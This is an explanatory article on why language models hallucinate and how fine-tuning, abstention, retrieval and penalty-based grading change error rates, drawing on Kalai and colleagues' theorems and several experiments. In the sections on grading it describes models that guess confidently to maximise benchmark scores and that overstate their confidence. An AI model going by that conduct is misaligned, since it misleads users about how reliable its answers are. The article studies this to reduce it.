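# Training language models to hallucinate less, and whether fewer errors mean better understanding

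## Hallucination, fine-tuning and the ways an error rate can fall

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities acquired from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and they are as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right. Researchers call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations. Developers have reduced them by training models further on examples and human judgments, rewarding models for admitting ignorance, and having them consult documents. Researchers disagree about whether a model that makes fewer errors also knows or understands more.

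A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each date had the right format, and nothing in the output marked it as a guess.

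Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the text that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original news article says the agency approved it in 2019. Anyone who has the article can catch the error. The birthday answers are extrinsic hallucinations because the question contains nothing to check them against, so the reader needs an outside record.

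An output can be unfaithful to its source and still be true. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is correct about the world but wrong about the document. Bang and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from factual error. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer host, its answer is out of date but agrees with everything it was given, so they do not count it as a hallucination. The choice of definition therefore affects what a benchmark measures, since a test that compares answers with a list of correct ones marks Tokyo wrong just as it would a hallucination.

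### How developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in passages of text, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. Facts stored in its weights are its parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts it reads in a document. Pretraining also makes the model tend to guess at facts that the text seldom mentions.

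A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, also named Bush, but it gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training is everything developers do after the base model to get from the rambling output to the short one, and to improve the model well beyond that.

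Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect questions and the answers the model should give, then continue training the model on this smaller, chosen set with the same next-token objective. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts. Some 40 contractors supplied the project's human data.

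Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between answers in place of example answers. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. For InstructGPT, this stage used 33,000 prompts. Truth affects the score only to the extent that the people comparing answers noticed it and preferred it.

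In the last stage of RLHF, the policy update, the model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. Without the penalty, the model could start producing text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers can also use other rewards in the same kind of update, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer or credit for an honest "I don't know".

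Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. They showed that the reward can be calculated from the probabilities of the model that best solves the RLHF problem. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new probability and its starting probability. Comparing two answers cancels the shared term. Developers can therefore use this scaled logarithm in place of the score in the preference formula, and train the language model on the pairs directly. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

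In retrieval grounding, a search system responds to a question by fetching passages that seem relevant, from the web or a private collection, and adding them to the prompt. The model writes its answer from these passages, and in this basic form its weights don't change. Bang and colleagues contrast this with abstention, or declining to answer, which prevents a hallucination without adding any factual knowledge. Retrieval does add knowledge, but only to the prompt, so the model no longer has it when the search is removed. The model may also misreport a page it has just fetched, the same mistake as in the Ebola-vaccine example.

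### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Most of the figures on hallucination come from tests with short questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used one, SimpleQA, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and each has a single undisputed answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that includes a wrong answer is marked incorrect even if the model hedges. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A model that names the right player but adds that another may also have scored is marked incorrect.

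Two quantities are enough to describe such a result. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model attempts, and *p* the share of its attempts that are right. Then:

- accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is *ap*;
- the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, is *a*(1 − *p*);
- the abstention rate is 1 − *a*.

The share of questions a model answers correctly (*p*), the share it declines to answer (*a*) and its error rate add up to one. The error rate therefore falls if either *p* or *a* rises, and a model that answered nothing would have an error rate of zero.

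Suppose a model attempts all 1,000 questions of a test and gets 400 right and 600 wrong, so that *a* is 1 and *p* is 0.4. Its developers change something, and on the next run it makes 300 errors. Any of five different changes could produce this drop.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | *a* | *p* | Right with search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 400 | 600 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 400 |
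| Learning new facts | 700 | 300 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 700 |
| Recalling stored facts better | 700 | 300 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 700 |
| Abstaining on the shakiest answers | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 400 |
| Abstaining indiscriminately | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 200 |
| Looking answers up | 700 | 300 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 400 |

The error count alone cannot distinguish any of the five changes from another. The number of correct answers helps a good deal. It stays at 400 when the model withholds its shakiest answers, drops to 200 when it withholds answers at random, and rises to 700 in the other three cases. Repeating the test without search then identifies the model that looks answers up, because it falls back to 400 right and 600 wrong. Learning new facts and recalling stored facts better still produce identical counts, and no further counting on the same 1,000 questions will separate them.

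AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives odd results on these cases. It defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, or *a*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *ap*). The starting model's rate is 600 out of 600, or 100%. After the model learns 300 new facts, its rate is 300 out of 300, still 100%. Selective abstention lowers the rate to 50%. Indiscriminate abstention lowers it to 37.5%, the best score of the four, despite losing 200 right answers. It is reasonable to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, but this differs from how often the model is wrong across all questions.

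Real models abstain selectively but imperfectly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran SimpleQA on two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. Judged on errors alone, GPT-5-mini looks nearly four times as good, but it also gave fewer correct answers. They then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, almost the same as o4-mini's original results.

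So nearly all of the difference in errors came from *a*. But GPT-5-mini still tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong. It was right on 43% of its attempts when it could abstain and 22% when it had to guess, whereas random abstention would have left those percentages about equal. It also withheld some answers that would have been right.

### Learning a fact or recalling it

Distinguishing learning from better recall requires checking whether the model, before the change, already stored the 300 facts that it later got right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this from the model's behaviour alone. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact that the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact that it stored but cannot recall.

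The test uses a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact in question. The model either completes the sentence or answers a direct question placed after the same passage. It does so eight times. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right, the model counts as *encoding* the fact. To count as *knowing* the fact, it must pass the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage, two asked in one direction and two in the other. A model can therefore encode a fact without knowing it. For example, it might reply correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

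The gap between what models encode and what they can recall is large even in strong models. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that encoded 95–98%, yet could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Better recall is therefore a realistic way for an error rate to fall. I would not apply the 95–98% figure to facts in general, since developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training and models may encode much less obscure material. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the context, and switched reasoning off during the encoding test, but a long passage still provides clues, so a correct completion is only indirect evidence that the model has stored the fact.

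Other researchers examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing an output. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict some property from these states, such as whether a statement is true. A model has hidden knowledge when facts can be read more accurately from its internal states than from its outputs or output probabilities. If the old model already had hidden knowledge of the 300 facts, that would be evidence of recall.

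### What the disagreement is about

Some people think fine-tuning corrects a text predictor's outputs without changing the underlying predictor. Others think it improves how a model uses its knowledge, or its knowledge of its own limits.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, from the paper *LIMA*, is a well-known claim close to the patching view. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and the later stages teach it which format to use with people. Lambert accepts part of this. He has long described post-training as elicitation, which draws out abilities the base model already has, and compares it with a Formula 1 team improving a car over a season on the same chassis. But he thinks "superficial" is wrong. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems leads base models to write out long chains of reasoning, and their scores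 then rise on a range of reasoning tests. He expects the elicitation view to hold only where post-training is light.

His evidence concerns reasoning, which can't recover an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. For facts, elicitation may well account for most of the improvement. That would not make the patching view right, because a model that retrieves a stored fact it used to get wrong has better recall and is more accurate. An error that survives inside the model doesn't always count against it either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers, much as a doctor knows medical myths without repeating them as fact.

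Much of the argument depends on distinctions that the word "know" tends to blur. Knowing a fact means being able to produce it reliably, however the question is worded; the four-question test above is one strict test of this. Knowing that one knows it means being able to tell one's reliable answers from one's guesses. Researchers measure this as calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking models for a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came back. The stated percentages were consistently too high, although accuracy rose with confidence.

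A model can be good at judging when to abstain while knowing very little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In the 1,000-question example, the model improves in this way by abstaining on its least reliable answers, but the number of facts it can state stays the same.

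Understanding a subject requires more than giving correct answers and declining to answer when one lacks the information, though philosophers disagree about exactly what it requires. At a minimum, it involves seeing how facts depend on one another and applying them to new cases. A model might give the correct time of high tide at a thousand ports and decline to answer for every port it had no data on, yet be unable to predict how the tides would change if the Moon were closer.

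## What theory says about errors before and after fine-tuning

Learning to predict text is enough to make a model state falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and colleagues proved this in 2025 by showing that writing a valid text is harder than judging whether a given text is valid. For example, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. Their proof also shows that more knowledge is only one way to reduce these errors.

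### The Is-It-Valid problem

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays in a fixed format. The set V contains the |V| valid texts, and the set E contains the |E| errors. The training data come from a probability distribution *p* that gives errors zero probability. Pretraining fits the model's distribution, *p̂*, to samples from *p*. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from *p̂* is in E.

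Kalai and colleagues then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts, in the proportions of the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model needs no extra training to serve as the classifier. One looks up the probability it gives to a text and counts the text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is:

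err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For a birthday, it is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. It considers the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and is the gap between how often the model writes one of them and how often the training distribution produces one.

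The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the examples, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. If it rejects valid texts, the model must give each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model writes texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution, so errors must make up the difference.

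### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over training texts *x*. Suppose a model writes texts from above the threshold 60% of the time, but they make up only 50% of the training distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of these texts by a number slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this adjustment has size exactly δ, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If training has reached a minimum, the slope is zero and so is δ, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

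A poor model can have a small δ. One that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, much as a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but useless. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise notes that, under the general definition, a constant function can be calibrated if all statements fall into one group, and only finer groupings force the model towards the true distribution. Because the condition is so weak, the theorem covers poor models as well as good ones. Post-training can increase δ, and OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 show worse calibration after reinforcement learning than before.

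### How to make no errors without learning anything

An invented example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose 90% of texts about a certain person give the right birthday and the other 10% give it as unknown. The valid texts are then the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. The table compares three models.

| Model | err | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
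| Never saw the date; guesses 90% of the time and abstains 10% | 89.8% | 45% | 0 | 89.5% |
| Never saw the date; always abstains | 0% | 45% | 0.9 | none |
| Learned the date; gives it 90% of the time and abstains 10% | 0% | 0% | 0 | none |

The guessing model abstains exactly as often as the texts do, so adding honest abstentions to the training data does not stop it from guessing. The model that always abstains makes no errors, but its misclassification rate is still 45%, so it is no better than the guessing model at telling the right date from a wrong one. The bound permits zero errors for this model because δ has risen to 0.9, and for the model that learned the date because err_iiv has fallen to zero.

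A lower error rate does not show that a model has learned anything. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, that never hallucinates. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

The theorem does support the inference if the model remains calibrated. Rearranged, it shows that err_iiv is at most half the sum of err, |V|/|E| and δ. A calibrated model that makes few errors must therefore have probabilities that separate valid texts from randomly chosen errors. A base model answers about as often as its training text does, so fewer errors are evidence that it better distinguishes true from false. Once post-training has changed how often the model abstains, the error rate alone no longer provides that evidence.

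### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives a numerical estimate of how many errors to expect from a base model on facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. Turing wanted to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn from a source has not appeared before. His estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

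Suppose a sample contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next mention has about a 20% chance of concerning someone not in the sample.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to language models. A calibrated model writes about unseen facts roughly as often as they come up in the world's text, but it has no information about them, so nearly everything it writes about them is false. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that makes up a whole sentence of this type will almost always describe a lunch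 that nobody had. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, about half of the model's own statements about lunches should be false.

That theorem covered only text written without a prompt and made no allowance for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

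err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The correction for sample size lowers the bound by nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples, but by only half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about sr, so the bound can hardly be raised for facts of this type.

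The model in that construction memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once (singletons), so the result does not imply that models forget such facts. The model's errors all concern facts it never saw, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many of those there are. A real model that also fails to retain some singletons will do worse than the bound.

More data may help less than one would hope. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample. Developers also delete duplicate documents from their training data.

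Miao and Kearns tested how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely agree with the theory. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made their models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well. The models then hallucinated less because they gave less probability to unseen statements. In the theory, this corresponds to reducing errors by increasing δ.

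### Errors that have other causes

The singleton rate does not explain every hallucination. Models used to be notorious for inventing references to books and articles. But most publications appear repeatedly on web pages, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would.

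A model can also make errors because it represents a problem badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, when it has one. Models receive text in tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. The Is-It-Valid theorem also covers such errors, since a model that represents a problem badly also misclassifies answers to it. For example, a model that completes sentences from only the previous two words can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of". On an even mix of such sentences about men and women, it must be wrong at least half the time.

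These errors matter for the dispute because correcting them takes a better model. R1's predecessor could have avoided its mistakes about the letter D by abstaining, but R1 gives the correct number. Kalai and Vempala similarly distinguish arbitrary facts, which one can only look up or remember, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, and a model that has learned the rule can apply it to numbers it never saw. There is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get such facts wrong. The singleton bound therefore applies where understanding helps least, such as to a stranger's birthday, and sets no minimum error rate for a subject like the tides, where the facts depend on one another.

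### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could remove the remaining errors by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *q* of being right therefore has an expected score of *q*, while abstaining scores zero. Some answer always has a *q* above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. For example, a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point.

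Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade in this way, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, but an unhelpful "I don't know" might still get 3 or 4, while a fair response that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a reward model that favours long, confident answers also encourages guessing over admitting uncertainty during RLHF.

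The remedy is an old one from school examinations, to take off points for mistakes. Choose a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q* − *t*. So answering scores better on average than abstaining when *q* is above *t*, and worse when it is below. The table shows this calculation for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

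| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The preprint on OpenAI's site mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 has the correct value of 3.

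Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, it is unclear how cautious a model should be, and developers will argue over which penalty is fair. If the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the stated number and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary calibration scores, which would rate a model as perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and gave its confidence as 0% each time, even though it was hallucinating.

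### Abstaining well requires information

To cut errors while keeping most of the right answers, a model needs some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong.

Some of this information exists before any fine-tuning. If a base model gives each of 365 dates about the same probability, those probabilities are good evidence that it hasn't learned the birthday. That evidence is lost when the model writes out a single date. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured how well probabilities separate correct from incorrect answers, using the average log-probability that base models gave to the words of their own answers. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher average 78% of the time in the Llama model with one billion parameters and 86% of the time in the one with eight billion. For three Qwen3 models the figure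 was between 73% and 78%, with the largest model lowest. Chance would be 50%, so the signal is useful but far from perfect. Extra practice on the questions with low averages left hallucination unchanged, whereas training the models to abstain on them reduced it.

A model can also decide whether to abstain by checking whether its answers agree. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked each model whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's reported scores.

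| Model | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's errors fell by two thirds although its weights had not changed, so it cannot have learned any facts. Its share of right answers also fell, by seven points, which would count against it on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Depending on the model, between about two thirds and four fifths of the withdrawn answers were wrong, compared with less than half of the original answers. So the models had usable information about their own reliability, and the extra step used it.

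When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for an error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. With the check and the scoring stated in the question, scores improved at every penalty, including zero, where the model compared its two answers and picked the better one.

Therefore, if a model makes fewer errors after fine-tuning but keeps most of its right answers, this is evidence that it has a working signal of how reliable its answers are and a policy that acts on that signal, though not that it has learned any new facts.

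### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers have argued that no amount of training can remove hallucination. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), treats truth as a function that assigns a correct output to every input, then uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. The proof puts all the language models in one list and all possible inputs in another. It then defines a truth function that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. The paper extends the argument to show that each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, and that the same problem affects any computable language model.

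Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Their lower bound applies only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models, and Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The disagreement is largely about what counts as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which also uses diagonalisation, illustrates the limit with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is wrong, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. But if a hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood, a refusal is not a hallucination, and it is the right response to this request.

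*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how much of the inevitability claim holds when a system may abstain. In some domains, any computable system that must give a definite answer to every question will sometimes be wrong. If it may abstain, it can avoid all errors, but only by limiting the questions it answers. A standard example from computability theory mixes programs that eventually print "yes", programs that eventually print "no", and programs that run for ever. A system that always responds in finite time cannot classify all the "yes" and "no" programs correctly, so to avoid errors it must abstain on some of them. The limit is real, but few people ask chatbots such questions.

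Diagonalisation also does not establish how often errors occur. A model may err on infinitely many inputs that together have a tiny probability. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but argues that sufficient training data of good quality can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. Sufficient data is hard to get for arbitrary facts, such as who attended a town meeting, because the meeting's notes may be the only record. In practice the singleton rate is more informative than the diagonal argument, because it puts a number on errors for a recognisable class of questions.

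### Avoiding falsehood by saying less

A model can also reduce its errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a generator that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. The paper shows that the generator can eventually produce only valid strings, but its method may cover a smaller and smaller part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or suffer mode collapse, meaning that it fails to produce the full range of valid ones. This conflict disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings marked as such. Human feedback supplies such examples and pretraining does not, so post-training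 can in principle reduce falsehoods without narrowing what the model says.

*Innovation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on calibration. It defines a model's innovation rate by the probability the model gives to statements absent from its training data, and proves that hallucination grows in proportion to this rate. The paper also finds a gap in the original bound by Kalai and Vempala. Under their weaker assumptions, an error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound can no longer rule out hallucination falling to zero. A further assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts does rule this out.

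This means a fine-tuned model can have a low error rate because it tends to avoid new statements of any kind. That is harmless for birthdays, where a new statement is nearly always false, but it would be a loss in a subject with rules, where a model that understands the rules can make many new, true statements. Counting errors on short factual questions would not reveal this loss.

### What the assumptions leave out

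The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one correct answer with one way of writing it, and that the test questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Chatbots are used under messier conditions, which mostly make errors more likely. Real training data contain conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a base model will reproduce, and users ask odd questions that few training texts resemble.

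The singleton theorem also assumes that every answer is independent of the others and equally likely to be any of the candidates, which can make its minimum error rate too high. Real facts are often partly guessable. A name gives some indication of a person's nationality and age, so a model that has learned such patterns can do better than chance on facts it never saw. The 20% in the birthday example is a reasonable minimum for birthdays, but not for a mixed set of questions in which some answers follow from others.

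The framework also treats all errors alike. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, and so does one that is entirely false. Partial answers, such as "some time in autumn", fit poorly into a scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know". The theory cannot deal with a question whose meaning depends on something the user left out. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

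The result about grading holds for any system, with or without search, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. Search also does little to help a model that miscounts letters.

The argument about incentives is the least mathematical part of the theory. Guessing certainly maximises the expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but developers don't necessarily train their models to maximise that score above all else. Leaderboards put pressure on them to do so, yet OpenAI itself accepted a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors when it released GPT-5-mini, which was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it left more than half of the questions unanswered.

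## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback

Fine-tuning can add hallucinations as well as remove them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained how in an April 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. He described a base model's weights as holding something like a database of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model a simple procedure for retrieving them. On this account, if a training example gives a correct answer that the database lacks, the model learns to output something of the right form whether or not it has the fact. Training it to reply "I don't know" to a question it could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows. The people who write training answers can't see what the model knows, so they will make both mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Schulman attributed some hallucinations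 to "pattern completion", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty. He expected reinforcement learning to help, because it scores answers that the model has produced.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. Their questions came from Wikidata, a public database, and had forms such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model already had, they asked each question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

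- *HighlyKnown* (24% of facts): the most probable answer is right in all ten prompts.
- *MaybeKnown* (23%): it is right in some of them.
- *WeaklyKnown* (17%): it is never right, but at least one random sample is.
- *Unknown* (36%): none of the 170 answers is right.

They fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size, varying the share of Unknown facts from 0% to 100%, and tested it on facts that were not in the training set. The model had to answer every question, so when it no longer gave the right answer, it gave a wrong one.

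The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples barely changed this peak. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set, and training on the Unknown facts had clearly reduced its accuracy. With an even mix of known and Unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%.

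A simple formula fits the results well. If *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and *U* is the same for Unknown facts, then

accuracy (in %) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Learning the Unknown half of an even mix should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, and it did. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that never appeared in training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

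The damage was greatest when all the training facts were Unknown. At the best stopping point, the model trained on these facts still got 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions right, which are questions the base model had reliably answered. After 50 passes, it got only 55.8% right.

The same experiments also give good evidence that fine-tuning can improve recall. Training on MaybeKnown facts instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown facts. The training set did not include the tested facts, so the model must have become better at producing what it had already stored. This is hard to explain under the superficial alignment hypothesis, because both training sets taught the same format and differed only in their facts.

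Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early, which looks easy but may work less well with ordinary training data. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) studied long answers, which can contain many unfamiliar claims. One answer in the LIMA dataset cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the claim that the brain's glial cells migrate, and few models will have retained that reference. Wu and colleagues measured how uncertain the base model was about each claim, removed the most uncertain quarter and had a language model rewrite what was left.

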